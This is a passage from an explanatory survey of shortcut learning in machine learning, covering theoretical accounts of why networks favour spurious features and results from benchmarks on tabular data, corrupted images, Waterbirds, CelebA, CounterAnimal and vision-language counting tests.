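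The last phase takes up most of training and resembles gradient starvation. Majority examples now have large margins, so they contribute less to the gradient. The shortcut's weight grows more slowly but doesn't fall, and the growth of the XOR weights is exponentially suppressed. As d increases, accuracy tends to 1 on the majority group and to 0 on the minority group. By then, the network has processed enough examples that it would have learned XOR had there been no shortcut.

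The theorem requires the minority share λ to shrink faster than 1/log d as the number of inputs, d, grows. This function falls slowly, from 0.22 at a hundred inputs to 0.07 at a million, but the condition still excludes any fixed share. Only the last phase requires this condition. The theorem describes the network after a set number of steps, so it does not show that the shortcut would dominate forever.

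If the minority share λ stays fixed, the model probably stops relying on the shortcut alone. LaBonte and Muthukumar explain why with a simplified model of a single hidden unit. The shortcut's contribution to the margin stops growing at log((1 − λ)/λ), where the model's confidence equals the shortcut's actual success rate. The model still misclassifies the minority examples, which keep increasing the XOR weight at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ)·log((1 − λ)/λ). If the XOR weight starts at 0.01, their formula implies that it takes about five times as long to overtake the shortcut with a 1% minority as with a 10% minority, and about 32 times as long with a 0.1% minority.

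Their simulations, with a hundred inputs, broadly agree with this analysis. When the minority was large enough, some hidden units learned the XOR rule later in training, and the network eventually classified both groups correctly. Other units kept the shortcut, so the network contained two nearly separate parts. This evidence is preliminary, since nobody has yet proved the result for a full network. The findings matter for two popular remedies. Just Train Twice assumes that networks learn the shortcut first, as they do here, while last-layer retraining assumes that they also learn the core feature, an assumption that fails in the case the theorem covers.

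### The preference for large margins

In the XOR problem, the core feature is harder to compute than the shortcut. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, show that training can favour a shortcut even when both features are equally simple and the core feature predicts the label perfectly. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs each. One input, the core feature, was the label itself. Another was a shortcut that matched the label 90% of the time and took values ten times as large. The remaining 298 were noise.

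The model classified every training example correctly, with a loss of about one billionth. When the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time, accuracy fell below 40%. On new examples, accuracy was about 90% where the shortcut was right and about 30% where it was wrong. Using the label input alone would have given 100% accuracy in both cases.

Training favours a few strong or simple features because of how gradient descent selects among models that all fit the training data. In a linear model with cross-entropy loss, it moves towards the max-margin solution, which has the smallest sum of squared weights that gives every example a margin of at least 1. An input that takes the values ±10 produces a margin of 1 with a weight of 0.1, which adds 0.01 to the sum. An input that takes the values ±1 needs a weight of 1, which adds a hundred times as much.

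The shortcut gets a tenth of the training examples wrong, but the model can correct these exceptions with small weights on noise inputs that happen to distinguish them. The squared weight this takes is roughly proportional to the number of exceptions divided by the number of noise inputs. If there are few exceptions and many noise inputs, using the shortcut plus noise needs less squared weight than using the core feature. Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin solution then depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature, provided the shortcut's values are large enough. The noise doesn't help classify new exceptions, so the model gets most of them wrong.

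Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that the spurious feature takes large values. They observe that fitting more examples requires larger weights, and confirm this on two image collections. Using core features to fit only the minority of examples that the spurious feature gets wrong therefore takes much smaller weights than using them to fit every example. The solution with the smallest weights uses the spurious feature for the majority and the core features mostly for the minority. If fitting the minority takes nearly as large weights as fitting the whole set, relying on the spurious feature barely reduces the weights, so the spurious component must be small.

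Shah and colleagues seem to argue the opposite, since they criticise networks for settling for small margins when using all the features would give larger ones. But they measure the margin as the distance in the input from an example to the decision boundary, while Puli and colleagues measure the score relative to the size of the model's weights. The two measures are equivalent in a linear model but can diverge in a network, as Pezeshki and colleagues point out. Morwani and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a very wide network with one hidden layer converges to the solution with the largest margin relative to its weights, and that this solution uses only the one feature along which a straight boundary can separate the classes. The same network can therefore have a large margin relative to its weights and a small margin in the input.

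### Ease of extraction and predictive power

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties of features that the other accounts often combine. Predictivity is how often a feature indicates the right label. Availability is how easily a model can extract the feature from the input. It depends, for example, on the feature's scale and how many pixels it occupies.

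They generated data with a core feature that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut that was right no more often but was more available. Since the two features were correlated, even an ideal classifier might use both. They therefore scored how far a network's predictions followed the shortcut rather than the core feature, and subtracted the ideal classifier's score. They call the difference shortcut bias, and it is zero when a network relies on the shortcut as much as the ideal classifier does.

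When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. With a large enough gap in availability, they did so even when it was less predictive. Deeper networks had more shortcut bias, while linear models had little. In another test, an image network had to base its predictions on the colours of a circle and a square. It relied more on the shape that covered more of the picture, even when the other was more predictive. This may help explain why networks rely on backgrounds, which usually cover more of a photograph than the object does. On Waterbirds images where the background did not match the bird, enlarging the bird, deleting patches of background or removing the background's colour all raised accuracy.

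Hermann and colleagues also give a proof that availability affects networks with the common ReLU activation but not linear ones. The proof relies on several approximations, and the difference between the two features first appears in a ninth-order derivative. It therefore predicts which feature the network favours but gives little indication of how strongly.

Hermann and colleagues' claim that linear models are almost unbiased seems to contradict Puli and colleagues, whose linear model depended heavily on the shortcut's scale. The difference probably comes from the data. Both of Hermann and colleagues' features were noisy, so no linear model could fit every example. That leaves a single best solution, and the model can offset a feature's larger scale with a smaller weight. Many solutions fit Puli and colleagues' data perfectly, and training selects among them by the size of their weights.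 A linear model with enough input features to fit its training data perfectly may therefore still have this bias.

Newer work suggests that availability and predictivity are hard to keep apart. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measures availability during training and finds that it rises as the shortcut's correlation with the label rises. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) combines the two in a single condition for a linear model: the shortcut wins early in training if

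β_s(2α − 1) > β_c,

where β_s and β_c are the sizes of the spurious and core features and α is the share of examples in which the spurious feature matches the label. The two sides are proportional to the first pull of gradient descent on each weight. A shortcut that matches the label 90% of the time needs to be only 1.25 times as large as a perfect core feature, while one that matches it 60% of the time must be five times as large.

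### Model size and memorised exceptions

A model that relies on a shortcut can reach zero training error only if it memorises the training examples that the shortcut gets wrong. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traces this memorisation to a small set of neurons. Altering these neurons greatly reduced accuracy on minority examples from the training data but hardly affected accuracy on majority examples.

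Larger models can memorise more, which might make them rely more on shortcuts. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, tested this by training models with extra weight on minority examples. When the task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where hair colour correlates with gender, the narrowest network had an error of 25.6% on its worst group. That error rose above 60% as the networks grew wide enough to fit all the training data, although average error fell. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, while the best model large enough to fit all the training data had one of 42.4%.

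They suggest that large models tend towards solutions that require memorising fewer examples. In their artificial data, the spurious features match the label in 90% of the 3,000 examples with almost no ambiguity, so a model that uses those features has to memorise 300 exceptions. The best rule based on the noisy core features is right only 84% of the time, which would leave about 480 examples to memorise. If the spurious features matched the label only half the time, there would be 1,500 exceptions, and the core features would be the better choice. This fits their results, in which increasing model size raised worst-group error when the majority was large and lowered it when the groups were balanced.

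The problem can also occur in small models, however. Puli and colleagues' linear model had fewer weights than training examples. Sagawa and colleagues also found that without the extra weight on minority examples, worst-group accuracy was poor at every size. Under ordinary training, a small model can misclassify minority examples with little effect on the average loss. Small models did better in these experiments only because the reweighted loss penalised such errors heavily and the models lacked the capacity to memorise the minority examples.

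### Amount of data, noise and the optimiser

Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The description consists of a rule and the corrections needed where the rule is wrong or uncertain. A complex core feature has a longer rule than a simple shortcut but needs fewer corrections per example, so it gives the shorter total description only when there is enough data. For example, if a shortcut is right 90% of the time, its corrections take about 0.47 bits per example. A perfect rule that takes 1,000 more bits to describe then gives a shorter total description after about 2,100 examples. If the shortcut is right 99% of the time, about 12,400 examples are needed, and if it is always right, more data of the same kind never favours the perfect rule.

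This account may explain why Shah and colleagues' networks kept using the noisy linear feature. That feature leaves a tenth of the examples completely ambiguous, which averages to 0.1 bits of uncertainty per example, compared with 1 bit when there is no feature at all. Learning the slabs would therefore require about ten times as much data when the linear feature is present as when it is absent. Shah and colleagues checked only that they had enough data to learn the slabs when the linear feature was absent. Kasetty and colleagues argue that more data can also do harm if it makes a network favour a complex feature that is unreliable in use. They found that networks moved between features in the predicted order on a partly artificial benchmark.

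Randomness in training may matter too. Li and colleagues found that a network trained on coloured digits learned colour quickly and did not rely mainly on shape until later. Smaller batches, which make each step of gradient descent noisier, reduced the network's bias towards colour, while adding noise to the images increased it. Their theory also predicts that full-batch gradient descent favours the shortcut and small batches favour the core feature. The theory assumes that the network already contains separate parts for the two features. LaBonte and Muthukumar found such parts in simulations when the minority was large enough, but it is unclear how often this happens in large networks.

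An optimiser that reduces the preference for dominant features helps when the dominant feature is spurious, but can hurt when it is not. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares SGD with Muon, a newer optimiser that learns different features at more similar rates, on images of handwritten digits with a spurious pixel added. When the pixel was faint, SGD did better because it concentrated on the digit, which was the dominant feature. When the pixel was bright, SGD concentrated on the pixel instead, and Muon did better.

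Developers can add to the bias when they choose between trained models. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between reliance on a spurious feature and error on data like the training data, so some reliance can improve the score on an ordinary held-out test. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* found that choosing training settings by overall validation accuracy produced models that relied strongly on a misleading cue.

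## How much accuracy is lost in controlled tests?

In controlled tests, the loss ranges from almost nothing to nearly all of a model's accuracy. It depends on which feature fails, what value replaces it and how well the model has learned to use the other features. Researchers deliberately corrupt a feature or break its correlation with the label, so they know what changed, which is often unclear when a deployed model fails.

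### Missing columns in tables

*TabFSBench* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 models on 12 tabular datasets, on subjects such as credit risk, heart disease and laptop prices. The researchers trained each model on all the columns. They then removed columns from the test data and filled each gap with the column's average in the training data, or with its most common value if the column held categories. In some tests they removed one column at a time. In others they removed several, either at random or in order of their correlation with the label.

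Cheng and colleagues measured the loss relative to the accuracy with all features present, so a fall from 80% to 72% counts as a loss of 10%. The table gives each model's average loss over the four tasks with two labels, and its rank among the 24 models. They do not state the order in which they removed features to get these averages.

| Model | Rank with all features | Loss with 20% removed | Loss with 40% removed | Rank with 40% removed |
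|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernNCA | 1 | 16.1% | 27.1% | 24 |
| CatBoost | 2 | 3.5% | 10.5% | 4 |
| LightGBM | 5 | 6.5% | 19.2% | 21 |
| UniPredict | 15 | 1.9% | 3.8% | 2 |
| NODE | 22 | 0.9% | 3.1% | 20 |

ModernNCA, which predicts from similar training examples, fell from first place to last. CatBoost and LightGBM both add up the outputs of many small decision trees, but LightGBM lost almost twice as much accuracy as CatBoost. UniPredict, a language model trained to make predictions from tables, started in the middle of the ranking and lost little accuracy.

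NODE, a neural network that imitates decision trees, lost even less, but it had little accuracy to lose. If two labels are equally common, a model that is right 66% of the time can lose only about a quarter of its accuracy before it does no better than guessing. On the credit data, NODE's accuracy stayed between 69.2% and 69.5% whichever column was missing. Five other networks scored exactly 69.5% every time, as they would if they gave every applicant the more common label.

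Losing a single feature can account for most of the drop in accuracy. In one series, which appears to come from the heart disease data, CatBoost scored 87.9% with all eleven features. Removing the feature most correlated with the label cut this to 66.3%, while removing any one of the other ten left it at 84.4% or higher. TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on artificial tables, fell only from 86.2% to 81.7% without the same feature. The other ten features therefore held enough information for about 82% accuracy, but CatBoost failed to use it.

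Across the 12 datasets, the loss in accuracy had a correlation of 0.74 with the importance of the removed features, measured as the sum of their correlations with the label. This correlation accounts for about 55% of the variation in the loss. Part of the correlation arises because removing more features increases both quantities.

Some loss is unavoidable because missing features can contain useful information. To estimate how much, Cheng and colleagues also trained models on data without those features. These models did consistently better than the original models did when the missing values were filled in, so part of the original models' loss came from relying on features that were no longer there.

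When features are redundant, a model can lose many of them with little loss of accuracy. On a table with 118 features for spotting duplicate business listings, removing half of them at random cut LightGBM's accuracy only from 97.0% to 96.4%, though ResNet, a neural network, fell from 95.3% to 85.2%. LightGBM's result calls for some caution, however. With all 118 features missing, a model that receives the same constants for every example must give every example the same label. Several networks scored 71.3% in this case, but LightGBM's listed score is 89.0%, which suggests that it was still receiving some information.

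Models that were more accurate on complete data also tended to be more accurate when features were missing. This is partly expected, because a more accurate model stays ahead if all models lose about the same amount of accuracy. The correlation is too weak to predict how a particular model will do, as ModernNCA's results show, and it may be weaker for other kinds of data. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy and robustness were only weakly correlated in a benchmark of 14 image corruptions.

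### What fills the gap

The training average is a favourable choice of replacement. Cheng and colleagues compared it with a random value and with each model's own default for missing data. The table shows accuracy with about half the features missing, apparently again in the heart disease data. MLP is a basic neural network that fills gaps with zeros by default.

| Model | All features present | Own default | Training average | Random value |
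|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 84.8% | 63.9% | 80.3% | 58.5% |
| TabPFN | 86.2% | 74.1% | 80.3% | 69.8% |
| CatBoost | 87.9% | 73.3% | 74.7% | 70.2% |

With the same amount of missing data, the MLP loses 4.5 points when missing values are replaced with the training average and 20.9 points when they are replaced with zeros. CatBoost's three scores differ much less. CatBoost would therefore rank well above the MLP in a comparison that used only zeros, but below it in one that used only averages. Llama 3 8B, a general-purpose language model, did better when missing values were not replaced (72.0%) than when they were replaced with averages (67.7%), because it takes each row as a list of names and values and does not need every column.

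The main TabFSBench results thus apply to missing data that someone has noticed and filled in sensibly. A sensor that silently reports zero is closer to the second column for the MLP, and one that reports nonsense values is closer to the last column.

Cheng and colleagues also filled gaps with rules written by a language model. With these rules, TabPFN scored about 86% even when every original feature was missing, compared with 51.8% when averages filled the gaps. No rule can estimate missing values from a row with no values left, so the rules must have used information about the missing columns. The test is therefore a poor guide to how well such rules would work in practice.

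In real data, values also go missing in groups. A patient who has not had an exercise test lacks every measurement from it, just as one contaminated blood sample spoils several results in Dekel and colleagues' example. Cheng and colleagues prepared a version of the heart data with gaps of this kind, but their main tests remove columns at random or by correlation. If the columns from one medical test are each other's best substitutes, random removal will understate the accuracy lost when they are all missing together.

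### Tabular foundation models

TabPFN is a tabular foundation model, meaning that it was pretrained on many tables. To make predictions for a new table, it receives some labelled rows as examples along with the rows to label, and it needs no further training. These models can also fail when the examples do not match the new rows.

Perciballi, Fall and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tabular Foundation Models Robust to Realistic Query Distribution Shifts*, tested this on six gut-bacteria datasets. Each feature is one species' share of the bacteria in a person's sample, and the label is whether the person has a condition such as cirrhosis or diabetes. They compared four tabular foundation models with random forest and XGBoost, two older methods based on decision trees. They altered only the rows to be labelled, not the example rows, and left the most informative species unchanged so that the models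 would still have the main evidence.

They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random person with the condition above a random person without it. The effect depended heavily on the kind of alteration:

- **Removing the most abundant of the other species** usually did little harm. On one diabetes dataset, it raised random forest's score by an average of 7.4 points, probably because the model had overfitted to those species.
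- **Turning small values into zeros**, as a less sensitive measurement would, cost a model called ContextTab up to 12.1 points. It raised the score of another, TabDPT, by up to 19.7 points.
- **Replacing zeros with values seen in other samples** did the most harm. TabDPT lost up to 32.1 points, while random forest and XGBoost held up much better.

Many individual predictions also changed. In the inflammatory bowel disease data, removing the largest number of species changed up to about 55% of predictions. That dataset has only 25 people in its smaller class, or about five in each test portion, so its results are uncertain.

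Perciballi and colleagues suggest that TabDPT fails because it looks for examples similar to the new row, and a row without zeros resembles none of them. Another possible reason is that TabDPT accepts at most 100 features and compresses larger tables, so a change in many unimportant species can alter all of its inputs. The researchers did not alter the informative species directly, but they rescaled all shares to a constant total after each alteration, so filling in zeros still shrank the informative species' shares.

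These models can distinguish useful features from useless ones, at least when only one feature changes at a time. *Architecture Alignment With Sparse Priors in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested TabDPT and a second model by scrambling single features. Both responded about ten times as strongly to relevant features as to irrelevant ones added for the test, though TabDPT responded more to the irrelevant ones than the other model did. These small responses could still add up when hundreds of irrelevant features change together, as in the bacteria data. *Beyond IID* (2026) reports that tabular foundation models also lose their lead over older methods on some unaltered data, when the test rows come from groups that were absent in training, such as new hospitals.

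### Corrupted images

Tests on images usually degrade the whole picture. Most are based on ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 object categories. The corruptions include noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression.

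A model's score on one corruption is the sum of its error rates over the five levels, divided by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network. The mean corruption error is the average of these scores over the 15 corruptions, expressed as a percentage. The newer ResNet-50 scored 76.7, so it made roughly three quarters as many errors as AlexNet on corrupted images. On clean images it made 55% as many (an error rate of 23.9%, against 43.5% for AlexNet), so much of the progress on clean images had not carried over to corrupted ones.

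Later test sets cover more corruptions and more tasks. For example, *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) uses one that adds ten new corruptions, another with twelve corruptions that account for a scene's 3D structure, and a third for locating objects in a picture.

A high score on ImageNet-C is now weaker evidence of robustness than it was in 2019. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) points out that image datasets gathered from the web already contain many blurred, noisy and compressed pictures. A model trained on them may do well because it has seen similar corruptions in training. The paper therefore introduces six new distortions that are very rare online, such as rebuilding a picture from tiles of other pictures or covering it with stickers.

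One large network scored 99.8% on clean pictures in 16 categories. On distorted versions, its score ranged from 24.6% (stickers) to 88.2% (a checkerboard of light and dark squares). Further training on the same distortions raised that range to between 67.4% and 97.8%, so the distorted pictures still held much of the information needed to classify them. The drops before this training don't show how much accuracy is lost in ordinary use, because Li, Klein and colleagues made the strongest distortions so severe that either people or a reference network could only guess. Comparing the models with people is more informative. The best models generally matched or beat the best of 19 human participants, although people did better than every model on the strongest version of one distortion.

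ImageNet-C remains difficult for some models. In *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026), a version of CLIP, which classifies images by matching them to captions, had an average accuracy of 25.7% across the benchmark's 15 types of corruption. Its accuracy was 55.0% under changes in brightness and 13.0% under Gaussian noise.

Models that answer questions about images can lose more accuracy from alterations that look mild to a person than from ones that look severe. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested nine such models on 869 questions with 133 kinds and strengths of alteration. The models answered between 85.3% and 90.7% of the questions correctly when the images were unaltered. Mild frosted-glass blur lowered accuracy by an average of 8.1 percentage points, while severe darkening lowered it by only 1.6.

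Most of the mild alterations lowered each model's accuracy by a point or less, but the worst alteration for each model lowered it by 26 to 34 points. When Saxena and colleagues asked the questions without any image, accuracy fell by 44 to 51 points, so the worst alteration removed between 55% and 76% of the benefit of having the image. All nine models are small or medium-sized, and anyone can download them. Li, Klein and colleagues tested two leading commercial models, but those date from 2024. Neither study shows how the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

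### Reversed correlations

A second group of tests keeps the feature accurate but changes its relationship to the label. The standard tests of this kind use three image datasets from around 2019. Each has an ordinary network as its baseline, and later researchers have raised the scores with corrective methods.

Pezeshki and colleagues tested gradient starvation on Colored MNIST, a coloured-digit task made by Arjovsky and colleagues. A model that used only shape could score at most 75%, while one that used only colour would score 85% in training and 10% in the test. The ordinary network scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test, so it had learned to rely mostly on colour.

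Sagawa, Koh and colleagues made the Waterbirds dataset for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds appear on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

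For the blond-hair task, the same researchers used unaltered photographs from CelebA, an existing collection of celebrity photographs. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs show blond men, about 6% of the photographs of blond people.

| Dataset | Label | Spurious feature | Accuracy with the training correlation | Accuracy where the correlation fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Low or high digit | Colour | 87.4% (training set) | 17.1% (test set) |
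| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | 97.3% (average) | 60.0% (worst group) |
| CelebA | Blond or not | Gender | 94.8% (average) | 41.1% (worst group) |

The Waterbirds average weights each group by its share of the training set, because the test set has a different mix. In CelebA, blond men are less than 1% of the test photographs, so misclassifying 59% of them lowers the average by only about half a point. There are only 180 such photographs, so the worst-group score has a standard error of nearly four points, and small differences between methods on this dataset mean little.

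Worst-group accuracy under ordinary training depends on how strongly large weights are penalised. The networks in the table had memorised almost all their training images, including the exceptions. When Sagawa, Koh and colleagues used a much stronger penalty, which prevented this, worst-group accuracy fell to 21.3% on Waterbirds and 37.8% on CelebA. Average accuracy was still above 95% on both, so the drop could not be seen from the average.

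### Separating the correlation from the difficulty

Some groups may be harder to classify even without a spurious correlation, so a low worst-group score doesn't prove that the correlation caused all the errors. Achara, Yahathugoda and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Right Regions, Wrong Labels* by training the same networks at two strengths of correlation. They adapted Waterbirds to segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel as landbird, waterbird or background. Bird type and background were unrelated in one training set and matched in 95% of images in another of the same size. The test set contained all four combinations of bird and background equally often.

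The table shows what happened to the pixels that belonged to a bird, for a network based on ResNet-50 with ordinary training.

| Result for bird pixels | Bird and background unrelated | 95% match |
|---|---|---|
| Right kind of bird | 91.6% | 83.4% |
| Wrong kind of bird | 5.7% | 12.6% |
| Labelled as background | 2.6% | 4.0% |

The correlation more than doubled the share of pixels labeled as the wrong kind of bird. The network still found nearly all of each bird, so checking only the outlines would have missed most of the change. If the whole increase came from the mismatched half of the test set, the error there rose by about 14 percentage points. The error rose less in a second type of network, from 6.1% to 10.0%. Three alternative training methods, including one designed to protect the worst-performing group, made little difference at the stronger correlation.

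The loss is much smaller than the collapse on Colored MNIST, but the two tests are not comparable. In Achara and colleagues' test, the bird's appearance still reliably predicts the label, whereas in the Colored MNIST training data, shape predicts the label less accurately than colour does.

### What planted features can show

When researchers plant a feature, they know what it is and can vary its strength while leaving the rest of the image unchanged. If accuracy then falls, they know the model relied on it. They can also check whether a method for detecting reliance finds the right feature. None of this is possible with CelebA, because gender correlates with many visible features, such as hair length and make-up, and researchers cannot tell from errors on blond men which of these features the network used.

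The size of the loss, however, depends partly on how researchers design the test. A model that follows only colour scores 10% on Colored MNIST because Arjovsky and colleagues made colour match the label in 10% of the test images. If they had chosen 50%, the same model would have scored 50%. Outside the lab, a correlation may weaken without reversing, in which case a test that reverses it overstates the loss.

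Planted features may also be unusually easy to learn. The colour in Colored MNIST covers the whole digit, and the background in Waterbirds fills most of the picture. Hermann and colleagues found that networks relied more on features that covered more of the image, so they might rely less on a fainter or smaller natural feature. Controlled tests could also understate the problem, since a natural dataset can contain several spurious features and a test that plants only one will not measure the others.

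Achara and colleagues also tested a case between planted and natural features. They selected real photographs of cats and dogs so that one animal appeared mostly indoors and the other mostly outdoors. A stronger correlation again widened the accuracy gap between typical and atypical scenes and led the networks to confuse the two animals more often. The effect therefore occurs in real photographs as well as in images of birds pasted onto new backgrounds. But the researchers chose the correlation's strength, so the result does not show how often correlations that strong occur in the data developers collect.

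## Do large pretrained models still rely on spurious cues?

Large pretrained models still rely on spurious cues, although some of the best-known cues, such as the backgrounds in Waterbirds, mislead them less than they mislead smaller models. Pretrained models learn from large, varied datasets, such as text and pictures from across the web, before developers adapt them to a particular task. This variety may weaken accidental correlations. For example, if the data contains enough cows on beaches, grass becomes a weaker clue that an animal is a cow. Variety can help only with correlations that have exceptions in the data, and it does not protect a model from narrower data that developers add later.

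### Counting parts that are not there

Vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, often report what an object usually looks like instead of what the picture shows. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 554 pairs of images. In each pair, one image shows a familiar subject with its usual number of parts, such as a rabbit with two ears, and the other is the same image edited to change that number, for example to four ears.

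The test covered 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and open models from the Qwen and Gemma families. The models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the edited ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. Sonnet 5 scored highest on the ordinary images (96.9%) but only 47.5% on the edited ones, below the open models Gemma-4-31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8-27B (62.1%).

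Poor counting explains only part of this. Accuracy on the edited images fell as the correct number rose, from 69% at two to 20% at seven or more. But 77% of the errors gave the subject's usual number. Each question had four options, so errors spread evenly over the three wrong ones would have matched that number only a third of the time. The models also overlooked missing parts more often than extra ones, giving the usual number in about 65% of cases where a part had been removed and 22% to 36% where parts had been added.

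The models rely on the identity of the subject, which they get from the picture. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, while blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points. A warning that some images had been altered raised it by the same amount. The main test was run with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so it may understate what GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5 can do, but switching reasoning on in four open models raised accuracy by only 3.8 points.

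This kind of test goes back at least to *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), which gave 91 kinds of animal an extra leg. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) found similar drops on other altered images, from 78.3% to 46.7% for GPT-5 and from 70.7% to 46.6% for Claude Sonnet 4. These errors may matter little in most uses, because nearly every real rabbit has two ears, but they do matter to someone who uses a model to look for exceptions, such as a missing part on an assembly line.

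### Misleading objects in real photographs

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies cues that occur naturally. The researchers started from 11,225 questions about images that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o labelled 1,717 of these errors as caused by a misleading cue, and human reviewers agreed in 194 cases. In one example, the model describes a person walking with ski poles as skiing. The researchers then generated images with and without each cue, keeping the question and the right answer the same. They kept 124 cues that changed accuracy by at least 30 percentage points in at least one of three models.

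Fifteen models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, correctly answered 15% to 38% of the 124 original questions, below the 41% expected from random guessing. They scored 64% to 85% on other questions from the same sources. The low scores exaggerate the problem, because the researchers chose questions that GPT-4o got wrong and other models often make the same mistakes. On the generated images with the cue present, the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini scored 50% and 51%.

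The 124 confirmed cases are about 1% of GPT-4o's errors. The true share of such errors is probably higher because the filters were strict, but most of the model's errors may have had other causes.

A large vision-language model can report an absent object just because the image shows a background where that object usually appears. In *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), a baseline model, apparently LLaVA-1.6-7B, made this error in 56% to 65% of test images that showed a typical setting without the object.

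### CounterAnimal

*A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced CounterAnimal, the best-known test of backgrounds in pretrained models, which was built for CLIP. The researchers collected photographs of 45 kinds of animal from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. For each animal, they kept two backgrounds, the one where a particular CLIP model did best and the one where it did worst. The best was usually a common setting and the worst a less common but plausible one. That model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass.

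The table shows results for some other models, each choosing among 1,000 categories. LAION-2B and DataComp-1B are collections of captioned web images, and DataComp-1B is more strictly filtered.

| Model | Training data | Common background | Uncommon background | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 (small) | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (larger) | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
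| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 (largest) | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (larger) | DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| ViT-B/16, not CLIP | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |

Networks trained only on ImageNet often had smaller drops in accuracy than CLIP models of similar size, which surprised researchers because CLIP had done better on earlier tests. But this test favours the ImageNet networks, because researchers chose its backgrounds using a CLIP model's errors. Wang, Lin and colleagues argue that the earlier tests favoured CLIP, because researchers had built them around the weaknesses of ImageNet networks.

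CounterAnimal also compares different photographs, so the animals on uncommon backgrounds may be smaller, partly hidden or in unusual poses. To check this, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, cut out each animal, placed it on grey and enlarged it. This should have eliminated the gap if backgrounds had caused all of it, but for a large CLIP model the gap only fell from 15.0 to 8.5 points. Backgrounds therefore seem to account for less than half of the gap, and some of the reduction may have come from enlarging the animals.

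Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) give an even lower estimate in *Concept Regions Matter*. They hid groups of similar image patches from a CLIP model and measured how much each group had contributed to its prediction. They called an error background-driven if the important patches lay mostly outside the animal. This was true of 6.2% of errors on common backgrounds and 7.3% on uncommon ones. These errors occurred in 2.0% of all photographs with common backgrounds and 3.4% of those with uncommon ones, so they explain only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap in error rate. Most errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. But a background could tip such a choice even when the model relies mainly on the animal, so this method probably undercounts background effects.

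Backgrounds had a larger effect when Agarwal and colleagues changed them deliberately. They used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 categories in 20 settings each. One CLIP model's accuracy fell by an average of 23.8 points, and the background caused about 16% of its errors. When they also shrank the object, that share rose to about a third, which fits the earlier finding that networks rely more on features that cover more of the image. Some of the drop in accuracy may come from flaws in the edited pictures.

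### Sentence patterns tied to subject areas

Language models can learn to use a sentence's grammar as a clue to its topic. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that correctly answers "France" when asked where Paris is located, and gives the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" The second question is nonsense, but its words have the same parts of speech, in the same order, as those in the first.

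To test this under controlled conditions, they trained OLMo-2, an open language model, on 21,606 additional statements that linked pairs such as Paris and France. Each type of fact, such as a city's country or a book's genre, always appeared in its own grammatical pattern. They then asked the model to complete new versions of the statements. The table shows accuracy for the largest model tested, which has 13 billion weights.

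| Wording of the statement | Pattern used for this type of fact | Pattern from another type |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words with the same parts of speech | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with a different pattern | 84% | 50% |

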